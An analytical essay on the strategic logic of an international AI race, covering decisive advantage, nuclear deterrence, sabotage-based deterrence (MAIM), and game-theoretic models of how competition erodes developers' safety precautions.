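Catching up would be pointless if the first developer to reach some level of AI capability won immediately. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such a level exists. They number the levels upwards from the present one and suggest that progress may be continuous enough that a one-level lead never lets the leader dominate everyone else. The leader might need to be at level 30 while its rivals are at level 15. Advocates of racing seem to assume that, at some level, a one-level lead is enough.

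On this view, the outcome depends on how many levels apart the two sides are, because there is no particular threshold to reach first. Very advanced AI would surely overwhelm a country that had only today's models, but that doesn't help a leader whose rivals have last year's version of the same AI.

AI that does AI research could still turn a short lead in time into a large lead in capability. At the recent pace, a seven-month lead is worth roughly 8 points on the index. If automated research made progress ten times as fast, a leader that reached this phase seven months early would gain about 80 points before its rival got there. By comparison, the frontier rose 33 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. A gap that is unimportant today could therefore be very important just before AI research is automated.

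Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a decisive advantage belongs to whoever controls the AI, and that control is hardest to keep during an intelligence explosion, when each system designs its successor before anyone has had time to understand it. So the faster the leader pulls away, the more likely it is that nobody gains the advantage. I think they are right that this lowers the expected value of winning, but it does not show that the leader's chance of control is small. Someone who expects alignment to be easy can accept the whole argument and still expect the leader to gain a decisive advantage.

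They also assign a value to each outcome. In their first table, a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone, which is a prisoner's dilemma. They then cut the value of a joint race to 1 because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is doubtful. Racing alone is now worth no more than joint restraint, so they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance, since racing still never does worse than holding back and does better (1 against 0) if the rival races. A state with any doubt about its rival would still race, unless the value of racing alone fell below 3.

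### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

A leader that stays far ahead still has to deal with its rivals' nuclear weapons. A country has a second-strike force if enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker. Submarines are the hardest part of that force to destroy because they hide in the ocean. AI might find them by combining faint traces from many sensors, and drone swarms might disable command posts before anyone could give the order to fire.

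To prevent retaliation, the leader has to find all of a rival's missile submarines. Suppose the rival has eight at sea, and the leader has a 95% chance of destroying each one before it fires. If those chances are independent, the leader destroys all eight only 66% of the time. At 99% per submarine, it succeeds 92% of the time, which still leaves an 8% chance that at least one submarine launches its missiles at the leader's cities.

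While the leader prepares, the defender can also build more launchers, add decoys, or adopt a policy of firing as soon as its sensors detect an attack. Rendall and colleagues note that AI might also make some nuclear forces easier to protect. None of this is certain, but the defender has the easier task because only a few of its weapons need to survive.

Deterrence can become less stable even if it never fails. A government that merely suspects its submarines are visible may put its forces on hair-trigger alert or let computers decide when to launch. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating that decision, and think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are falling behind. An AI race could therefore raise the risk of nuclear war even if no country gains the ability to win one.

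### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

If AI could disarm a nuclear power after all, the leader would be in a position like that of the United States between August 1945 and August 1949, when no other country had atomic bombs to retaliate with. The United States did not gain control of the world. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin. The United States moved B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but those aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. It supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade.

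One reason was that the United States had the technology first but too few bombs to matter. It had about 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, and each took a large team days to assemble.

Even a much larger arsenal might not have been enough. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. The committee did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe, so the Soviet Union could still have retaliated against American allies there.

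The United States was also unwilling to do what control would have required. Some Americans argued for a preventive war while the monopoly lasted, but President Truman rejected the idea. And the government thought it had more time. In the summer of 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, using a design that closely followed the American one its spies had obtained.

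Most of the differences between the American nuclear monopoly and a lead in AI favour the AI leader. Atomic bombs can destroy a city, but they can't govern it or help to design and build more bombs. Superintelligence might do all three. It might also offer ways to disable an army without killing millions, which would remove one of Truman's reasons for restraint. But China today can threaten America with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union couldn't do during the monopoly. The American case shows that a country can have a monopoly on a terrifying weapon and not conquer its rival when production is slow, the rival is large and the leader has scruples. At least one of those conditions would have to be different for an AI leader to conquer its rivals.

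### What the obstacles do to the prize

The laboratory in the earlier example shows how much these obstacles matter. It values a safe win at 100, a safe loss at 20 and catastrophe at 0. Racing adds 20 percentage points to its chance of winning and 10 to its chance of catastrophe. If arriving first always brings control, the laboratory should race.

Now suppose that arriving first brings control only with probability x. Otherwise rivals catch up or deter the leader, a balance of power survives, and both sides value that at 60. The gap between coming first and coming second shrinks from 80 to 80x. Coming second is also less bad than before, at 60 − 40x, so the laboratory has more to lose in a catastrophe. Racing pays only when

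0.20 × 80x > 0.10 × (60 − 40x)

which means that x must be above 0.3. If the laboratory has a 60% chance of staying far enough ahead, and then a 40% chance of overcoming its rivals' nuclear deterrents, x is 0.24 and it should hold back. The obstacles don't have to make control impossible. They only have to make it fairly unlikely.

### Attacking the leader

A rival might attack the leader rather than try to catch up or defend itself. As Katzke and Futerman argue, the belief that justifies racing also justifies attacking the racer. If superintelligence would leave China permanently at America's mercy, then an American project to build it threatens China's survival, much as a Chinese project would threaten America's.

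The attack has to come before the project succeeds, because if China could still deter the United States afterwards, superintelligence would not have been decisive. Katzke and Futerman think the most likely attack is a limited strike on data centres and chip factories, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons, in the hope that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. That hope might be mistaken, but having non-nuclear options makes an attack look safer. They also cite an AI-race war game in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader.

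The figures above show how closely the two decisions are connected. Suppose the rival has the same values, and expects the leader to arrive first unless somebody stops it. Doing nothing is worth 60 − 40x to the rival. An attack that stops the project without a wider war preserves the balance of power, worth 60, and an attack that starts a catastrophic war is worth 0. If w is the chance of such a war, attacking pays when

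60 × (1 − w) > 60 − 40x

or w < ⅔x. A rival certain that the leader will gain control (x = 1) should accept up to a 67% risk of catastrophic war. At x = 0.3, the lowest value at which racing made sense, the rival should still accept a risk of up to 20%. The leader can't consistently believe that the prize is big enough to race for and that its rival will sit quietly and watch.

This danger also makes racing less attractive to the leader. If racing adds 10 percentage points of risk from war to the 10 points from unsafe AI, the right-hand side of the laboratory's test doubles, and racing is worthwhile only if x is above 0.5.

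Better security does not solve the problem. Katzke and Futerman argue that China can keep pace if it can steal from the American project, and has more reason to attack if it can't. Tight security also tends to concentrate the project in a few guarded places, which makes a single strike more effective. A large project would be difficult to hide, because it uses a great deal of power, buys conspicuous amounts of equipment and employs people foreign spies can track. A rival that has not realized what superintelligence would mean might not attack, but it would not be racing either, so the leader would have no need to hurry.

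Rendall and colleagues are less sure that rivals would attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. An attack might not destroy the programme, and it is hard to imagine a government starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. History partly supports these doubts. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it.

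Yet governments have sometimes taken terrible risks to prevent a shift in power, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if the rival could see that an intelligence explosion was under way. They also worry about Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A crisis there could turn into a war over AI even if neither government had planned it.

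### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang tried to turn this danger into a source of stability in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Each major power would threaten to sabotage any project that seemed close to superintelligence. It would start covertly, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. If everyone expected such a project to fail, nobody would gain by starting one.

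MAIM would remove most of the reward for sprinting, and it would take fewer resources than winning the race. It might also give researchers time to make AI safer. But deterrence needs a line that both sides recognise, a reliable way to detect when someone has crossed it, and a threat that works, and AI makes each of these difficult.

If no single step in AI capability is decisive, it is hard to know where to draw the line. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but AI progress comes as a series of improvements, none of which looks worth a war, so a state could advance a long way by making them one at a time. A line drawn early forbids a lot of ordinary commercial research, but if it is drawn late, a fast intelligence explosion may be over before anyone can respond.

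Detection is also poor. As Rendall and colleagues observe, nobody can count AI capability the way spies count missiles, and even its developers measure it badly. Suppose 10 of a rival's 200 large data centres are running a forbidden project, and an intelligence agency flags 90% of those 10 but also 5% of the other 190. It would flag 9 data centres that are running the project and about 9.5 that aren't. More than half of its targets would be mistakes, and the victim of a mistaken attack would have strong reason to retaliate.

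*Against racing to AGI* raises further doubts about whether sabotage would work. Even in wartime, states' cyberattacks have seldom done severe and precisely targeted damage. AI could help projects find and fix their weaknesses, and guards and surveillance could keep saboteurs out. If the milder options stopped working, only missiles would be left, so MAIM would depend on a threat to bomb a nuclear power. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are also doubtful in their reply, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

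MAIM would probably be temporary. Bombing a data centre does not destroy an algorithm, and as methods and chips improve, a developer will need fewer machines to reach any given level of capability. Eventually the work could spread over many small sites that rivals cannot find. Long rivalry under MAIM might also make AI more dangerous, since each side would want systems that are good at watching, outwitting and disabling an opponent.

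Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still do not reject deterrence. A race also carries a risk of nuclear escalation, and they say they can't tell which risk is greater. They think deterrence deserves most consideration when there is strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage is close. But that is also when a government has the least time to check the evidence.

### Preparing to withstand a rival's lead

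A state could instead try to ensure that it could survive losing the race. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose this for the United States in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They think the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage is itself dangerous because it drives an all-out race. Their strategy is to make the US AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways of countering the weapons that a rival's AI might produce, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

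The idea comes from the Cold War, when both superpowers built forces that could survive a surprise attack. A country that knows it can survive a first strike has less reason to strike early in a crisis. Similarly, a country that expects to withstand a rival's superintelligence has less reason to bomb the rival's data centres, or to rush its own system into use before it is safe. In the calculation above, good defences lower x for both sides, which weakens both the motive to race and the motive to attack.

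Such defences carry less risk of war than a threat of sabotage, because nobody has to decide whether a foreign data centre has crossed a line. They are weakest against a sudden leap, since it is hard to prepare for weapons that only the leader's AI has devised. But if progress is gradual enough for defenders to keep adapting, a country can come second and remain independent.

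## How does a winner-take-all prize lead developers to cut safety?

A country that expects to stay independent after coming second has less reason to take risks to come first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) quantifies this idea in a model that many later models of AI races extend or respond to.

### The rules of the race

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

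This scoring rule puts capability and safety on the same scale, so a team that is 0.2 behind in capability can tie with the leader only by accepting 20 percentage points more risk of disaster than the leader does.

Winning with a safe AI is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0. Losing to a team whose AI is safe earns a consolation prize of 1 − e, where e is the teams' "enmity" towards each other. The prize gap between winning and losing safely is therefore e. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, the winner takes all, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

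Enmity does not require hatred. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, who later extended the model, point out that e can be high because the rivals are hostile or because the technology would give the winner a lot of power over the loser. It also depends on how bad a disaster would be. With W, L and D as the values of a safe win, a safe loss and a catastrophe, the conversion is

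e = (W − L) / (W − D)

The laboratory in the earlier examples valued these at 100, 20 and 0, which makes e equal to 0.8. If it valued catastrophe at −200, e would fall to 0.27, even though its view of its rival has not changed.

### How careful the leader can afford to be

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the rival can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth just under s − Δ to the rival, because that is its chance of a safe win. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The rival overtakes if

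s − Δ > (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. If the leader takes more care than this, it loses the race. Its best choice is therefore a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

The table shows the results for a lead of 0.2.

| Enmity | Consolation prize | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Rival's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
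| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 80% | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0.8 |

The 80% risk in the first row results from many small cuts, each of which makes sense to the team making it. Suppose both teams start completely safe. The rival would lose and get nothing, so it cuts its safety level to 0.79 and takes the lead. The leader gets back in front by cutting its own to 0.98. The rival cuts again, to 0.77, and this continues until the rival takes no precautions and the leader is at 0.2. With a consolation prize of 0.5, the rival gives up sooner. Once the leader is down to 0.4, overtaking is worth no more to the rival than staying behind, which gives it a 40% chance of half the prize.

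The leader wins in every row, but its expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 1 as the rival's consolation prize improves. Armstrong and colleagues give all the teams the same enmity, but only the rival's enmity enters this calculation. A leader that would be generous if it won gains from this only if the rival believes it. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) use the same model to show that a credible promise to give away part of the winnings works like a cut in enmity.

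The formula is slightly optimistic because it gives the safest of several equilibria. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the teams could also settle at safety levels of 0.3 for the leader and 0.1 for the rival, if ties go to the leader. The leader would lose if it took any more care. The rival's expected payoff is 0.15 if it lets the leader win and would be less than 0.1 if it overtook. The chance of disaster in this equilibrium is 70% instead of 60%. Emery-Xu and colleagues give a reason to expect the safer result. When they add luck to the race and then reduce it towards zero, the safety levels approach 0.4 and 0.2, as the formula implies.

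### Skill, recklessness and the number of teams

To find the average danger, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, differences in capability usually matter more than anything a team can gain by cutting safety. When µ is close to 0, the most reckless team wins, so no team takes any precautions.

With two teams, enmity of 1 and full knowledge of each other's capabilities, the average chance of disaster is 67% if µ is 1, 42% if µ is 2 and 23% if µ is 4. Nobody can do much to change µ, since it depends mostly on the technology, but Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches in which carelessness adds little speed.

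Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. If µ is 2, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. The leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second-best team, and the top two are usually closer together when more teams compete. In this example, the average gap between them falls from 0.67 to 0.33.

Adding teams can instead lower the chance of disaster when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take large risks, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. If µ is 10 and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

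In most later models too, having more competitors makes the race less safe. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) holds the industry's total resources fixed and finds that splitting them among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. China's dozens of AI developers might therefore make the race more dangerous even if none of them ever takes the lead. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging mergers to reduce the number of competitors.

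### When knowledge makes the race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* finds that teams can be safer when they know less. The table gives the average chance of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 1.

| What each team knows | µ = 1 | µ = 2 | µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% | 8% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% | 23% |

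A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's has an even chance of being ahead. Cutting safety a little makes it slightly more likely to win, but also adds danger in all the cases where it would have won anyway, so the cut is often not worth making. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought researchers were close to this position, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

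A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak and few if it is strong. The stronger team always wins in this case, so the winner can be reckless only if both teams are weak. When each team also knows the other's capability, even two very strong teams will race recklessly if they are close. Doubling µ makes close races about half as likely and races between two weak teams about a quarter as likely.

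Openness about capabilities is safer when the consolation prize is larger. With enmity of 0.5 and µ at 1, the chance of disaster is 42% if both teams' capabilities are public and 56% if each team knows only its own. A team that can see it is well behind has little reason to cut safety, because losing is not so bad.

Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes trust and agreements harder to build, an effect their model leaves out. Today's AI race doesn't exactly fit any of the model's three versions, because public benchmark scores give only a rough idea of a rival's progress.

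### What changes when luck matters

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Research is less predictable than that, so Emery-Xu and colleagues give the weaker side a chance. If a state's score is ahead of its rival's by d, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

where exp is the exponential function and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. With a score 0.2 ahead, a state has a 73% chance of winning if m is 5 and an 88% chance if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the highest score wins for certain and the original model returns.

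Luck generally makes states more careful, because cutting safety then raises their chance of winning by less. The next table shows the chance of disaster from these equations when one side has a 0.2 lead in capability and both sides know each other's capabilities.

| Decisiveness | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No luck | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| m = 10 | 76% | 51% | 2% |
| m = 5 | 58% | 15% | 0% |
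| m = 2 | 4% | 0% | 0% |

A consolation prize of 0.5 cuts the danger by a quarter when there is no luck, and by about three-quarters when m is 5. So a prize that seems too small to calm a race may still do so if the outcome is uncertain enough. But developers act on the value of m they believe in. If they believe a small lead will settle everything, they will behave as if there were no luck, whatever the true value of m.

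Luck also changes how information affects safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In their example, with enmity of 0.9 and µ at 1.44, states are safer knowing each other's capabilities only when decisiveness (m) is below 6.

Openness is dangerous when the race is close, and luck quickly makes close races safer. If the higher score always wins, two equal states with enmity of 1 take no precautions, because the slightest cut in safety would decide the race. If luck also matters, with m at 5, a slight cut barely changes the odds, and both states choose a safety level of 0.4. A state that knows only that it is weak becomes careful more slowly as luck matters more. The only finding that luck doesn't change is that states that don't know even their own capability are at least as safe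 as states that do.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the four combinations of openness and distance with cases from the Cold War:

- **Secret capabilities, apparently large gap.** In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4.
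- **Public capabilities, small gap.** The launch of Sputnik showed the United States that it was slightly behind in space, and President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, began to do so.
- **Secret capabilities, small gap.** South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme, and its rivals did not start programmes in response.
- **Public capabilities, large gap.** Most countries know they are far behind the nuclear powers and do not try to catch up.

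The cases fit the theory, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and four cases are too few to test it. The missile race was mainly a race to build more weapons, which is different from skimping on a weapon's safety. Countries without nuclear weapons also have other reasons for restraint, including the threat of retaliation and the help with civilian nuclear power they get in return.

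Emery-Xu and colleagues then drop the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If the loser's carelessness can also cause one, each side controls less of the total risk and has less reason to be careful. In the version where nobody knows any capabilities and enmity is 1, making the two sides equally responsible for the danger can halve the safety level they choose. This may well apply to AI, since a laboratory in second place can also lose control of a dangerous system.

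### How much of the danger comes from the prize

In *Racing to the Precipice*, all the danger comes from enmity, the gap between how much a team values winning and how much it values another team winning safely. If enmity is 0, every team chooses complete safety, because the only drawback of precautions is a lower chance of winning. Real developers have other reasons to hurry, because they want the benefits of AI sooner and much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people.

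In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate these motives. In the model, three laboratories go through the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. When they race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If all three followed a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, it would last 69 months and the chance would be about 4%.

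The racing laboratories hurry partly to win a commercial prize and partly because each bears only a share of the danger it adds. Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk. Removing it when each laboratory already bears the full danger of its own speed closes less. The average of the two orders is 65% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% if that chance is 25%.

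These percentages depend on how fast Gan expects laboratories to race. He takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then sets the laboratories' response to the prize so that they choose that speed. His calculation therefore shows how strongly the prize would have to influence laboratories to explain such a race, but it is not evidence that the prize influences them that strongly. It also suggests that a better consolation prize would leave a good part of the danger in place.

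Gan also gives a different answer on openness, because he considers laboratories that share their discoveries and not just news of their progress. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead by rushing, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Equal teams are the most reckless in Armstrong and colleagues' model because each can still pull ahead by cutting safety, which immediate sharing would prevent. Gan acknowledges that actual publication falls well short of this, since laboratories publish late and keep some of their research private.

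### What a single round leaves out

In *Racing to the Precipice*, one team always wins the race and builds AI. A team that chooses complete safety ensures that its own AI will be safe if it wins, but it can't prevent another team from building one. We can therefore use the model to compare the harm of a catastrophe with that of losing the race, but not with a world where nobody builds such an AI.

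This omission matters most when catastrophe is very bad. Suppose two laboratories value a safe win at 100, a safe loss at 20 and catastrophe at −200, and one is 0.2 ahead. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.75, so its expected payoff is 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 200 = 25. The rival's is 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 200 = −35. If both value a world without the technology at 60, both would be better off if neither built it, even though the leader is sure to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues list staying out of the race among the options missing from their model, and note that most countries have never had a nuclear weapons programme. Players can pause in other models, such as those of Roussel and colleagues and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

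Armstrong and colleagues also set aside enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. Such a team might deliberately sabotage the winner's precautions, and the model doesn't include that option either.

The other large omission is time. Each team chooses its safety level once, and its capability never changes. Armstrong and colleagues describe rivals cutting safety in small steps, but they calculate only where the process ends. In a longer race, the stakes can change. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as it went on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American government could forecast how long the work would take. It spent heavily to finish quickly, and later went ahead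 with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller still worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) found that players can also respond to each other when pairs of people race for money. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which paid more and moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe choices added to a player's risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

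People played no more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Their opponent's last move did predict them, and by one estimate the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the opponent had made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, but this effect was statistically significant in only some of the analyses.

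Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing, so the results need to be replicated. The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, unlike a shared catastrophe. But players also responded to safe play, and were more likely to switch to safe development after their opponent had played safe. A model in which everyone chooses only once can't include that response, and a developer deciding whether to slow down would want to know how strong it is.

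## How good must the consolation prize be before stopping pays?

Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose any level of safety between none and complete. Governments usually argue about the cruder choice of whether to race or hold back. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model that choice for RAND in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, each of two countries either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by moving resources away from reducing risk.

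One of two countries gets AGI first and receives A. The other receives B, the consolation prize of using AGI that somebody else built. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which covers the harm from loss of control, misuse and war. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower one still comes first with probability x, which is less than 0.5.

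Suppose the rival holds back. Accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first by 0.5 − x, and coming first is worth A − B more than coming second. Accelerating therefore pays when

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Let A be 100, x be 0.3 and c be 10. The left side is 0.2 × (100 − B), which is more than 10 whenever B is below 50. With these numbers, a country will hold back only if the second prize is worth more than half the first, even when its rival is certain to hold back.

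The table shows one country's payoffs with a poor second prize and a good one.

| | B = 20 | B = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 90 |
| It races and the rival holds back | 66 | 84 |
| Both race | 50 | 80 |
| It holds back and the rival races | 34 | 76 |

When the consolation prize B is 20, a country does better by racing whether its rival holds back (66 versus 60) or races (50 versus 34), so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When B is 80, a country does better by doing what its rival does, whether that is holding back (90 versus 84) or racing (80 versus 76), so the game is a trust dilemma.

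The threshold of 50 depends heavily on the other two numbers. The next table gives the second prize needed when A is 100.

| Shared cost | x = 0.1 | x = 0.3 | x = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 5 | 87.5 | 75 | 50 |
| c = 10 | 75 | 50 | 0 |
| c = 20 | 50 | 0 | −100 |

If racing barely improves the odds (x = 0.4) and the danger is large (c = 20), a country should hold back even if defeat is as bad as victory is good. But someone who believes in a winner-take-all threshold probably thinks B is low, and may also think x is low because a small head start would be enough to win. That person would have to fear catastrophe much more for restraint to make sense.

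### Why a good second prize still leaves a need for trust

Now suppose the rival accelerates. The country bears c whatever it does, because the rival has already created the danger, so c doesn't affect its decision. Accelerating gains it (0.5 − x) × (A − B), which is positive whenever the first prize is better than the second. It is therefore always an equilibrium for both countries to race, even if B is 99.

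A better second prize does reduce how much trust a country needs. Holding back pays if the chance that the rival also holds back is more than

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) / c

With the same numbers as before, a country needs to be 80% sure of its rival when B is 60, 40% sure when B is 80 and 20% sure when B is 90. A country that thinks its rival is as likely to race as not should hold back only if B is above 75. (How it could detect that a rival had stopped is a separate problem.)

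The claim that joint racing is always an equilibrium depends on the assumption that a single accelerating country creates all the danger, so a second one adds none. Abraham and colleagues themselves list this assumption as open to change. If the second racer added danger that lowered payoffs by a further 5, joining the race would be worthwhile only while 0.2 × (100 − B) was more than 5, where B is the second prize. If B were above 75, a country would hold back whatever its rival did, and trust would no longer matter.

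Trust would also stop mattering if coming second were better than coming first, for example because the follower could copy the technology cheaply and avoid the leader's mistakes. That happens in some markets, but few people who discuss decisive advantage expect it in AI.

### When losing means subjugation

Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive, since the second country gets some benefit from AGI. Many advocates of racing fear that the loser will live under the winner's control, which would make B negative. The same algebra applies. If B is −100, accelerating against a restrained rival gains a country 0.2 × 200 = 40, so it should hold back only if c is more than 40. A 10% risk of a catastrophe in which it would lose 400, four times the value of winning, makes c exactly 40. If B is −400, the threshold rises to 100, which at the same 10% risk requires a loss of 1,000.

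Fear of subjugation therefore doesn't make racing rational by itself, but it raises the level of danger at which racing stops being rational. It also makes mutual restraint less attractive, because in this model one country still wins even if both hold back. If winning is worth 100 and losing is worth −100, two countries that both hold back each have an even chance of being conquered and an expected payoff of 0. Such a country would want its rival to agree to build nothing at all, rather than to go slowly.

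The gap between the prizes also shrinks if winning is worth less. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled an American superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of America too, which would make a coup far easier. A government that took this seriously might value a safe national win at 70 instead of 100. In the first example, that would lower the second prize it needed from 50 to 20. But the people deciding whether to race may expect to hold that power themselves, in which case the risk of a coup might not lower the value they place on winning.

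### If the choice comes round again

In a second version of the RAND model, countries choose again each round. With probability p, nobody reaches AGI in that round and play continues. Each round without AGI also brings an interim return, such as profits from ordinary AI products.

One way to sustain restraint is a "grim trigger", in which both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both race for good. A cheat then has a head start for one round only but lives with the danger of a race until AGI arrives. If interim returns are the same whatever the countries do, restraint holds when

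c > (1 − p) × (0.5 − x) × (A − B)

With the original numbers and a 50% chance of AGI arriving in any given round, the right side is 0.1 × (100 − B), so any second prize B above 0 is enough. At an 80% chance, B must be above 37.5, and the minimum rises back to 50 as arrival becomes certain. A government that expects AGI within a few years, and would need most of that time to notice cheating, is close to playing the game only once.

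Interim returns matter more when AGI is far off. If careful development earns more each year than a joint race does, perhaps because customers trust the products, then a long enough wait makes restraint worthwhile no matter how large the first prize is. A longer wait strengthens the case for racing if racing earns more each year.

Repetition doesn't help in every model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, starts from a single-round game between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most growth but each side's best policy is to sabotage the other. Adding any of repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike, or "wonder weapons" made possible by AGI makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misalignment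 and proliferation. The two RAND papers disagree about repetition, but both find that restraint depends on a large enough shared danger.

### When a catastrophe can be worse than defeat

Roussel and colleagues model the danger explicitly rather than including it in a fixed cost. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W. Here W is the winner's advantage, whereas in the test for racing it was the value of winning. If W is 1, the winner takes all, and if W is 0, a safe loss is worth as much as a safe win. A catastrophe is worth −C. Even if C is 0, a catastrophe destroys the prizes, so it is exactly as bad as safely losing a winner-take-all race.

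A state can either pause or race. If it pauses and wins, its AI is completely safe. Racing makes it faster but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built, but one side always wins in their equations, so σ actually represents how much luck affects who wins. It is the reciprocal of Emery-Xu and colleagues' decisiveness, so a σ of 0.1 corresponds to a decisiveness of 10.

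Take two equal states with σ at 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82%. Since 15% of those wins end in catastrophe, it has a 69.5% chance of a safe win and a 12.3% chance of catastrophe. Racing therefore adds 19.5 percentage points of safe victory and 12.3 of catastrophe. If C is 0 and the consolation prize is L, the two effects balance when

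0.195 × (1 − L) = 0.123 × L

which gives L = 0.195 / 0.318 = 0.61. With a consolation prize above 0.61, each state prefers to pause if the other does, even though it considers a catastrophe no worse than total defeat.

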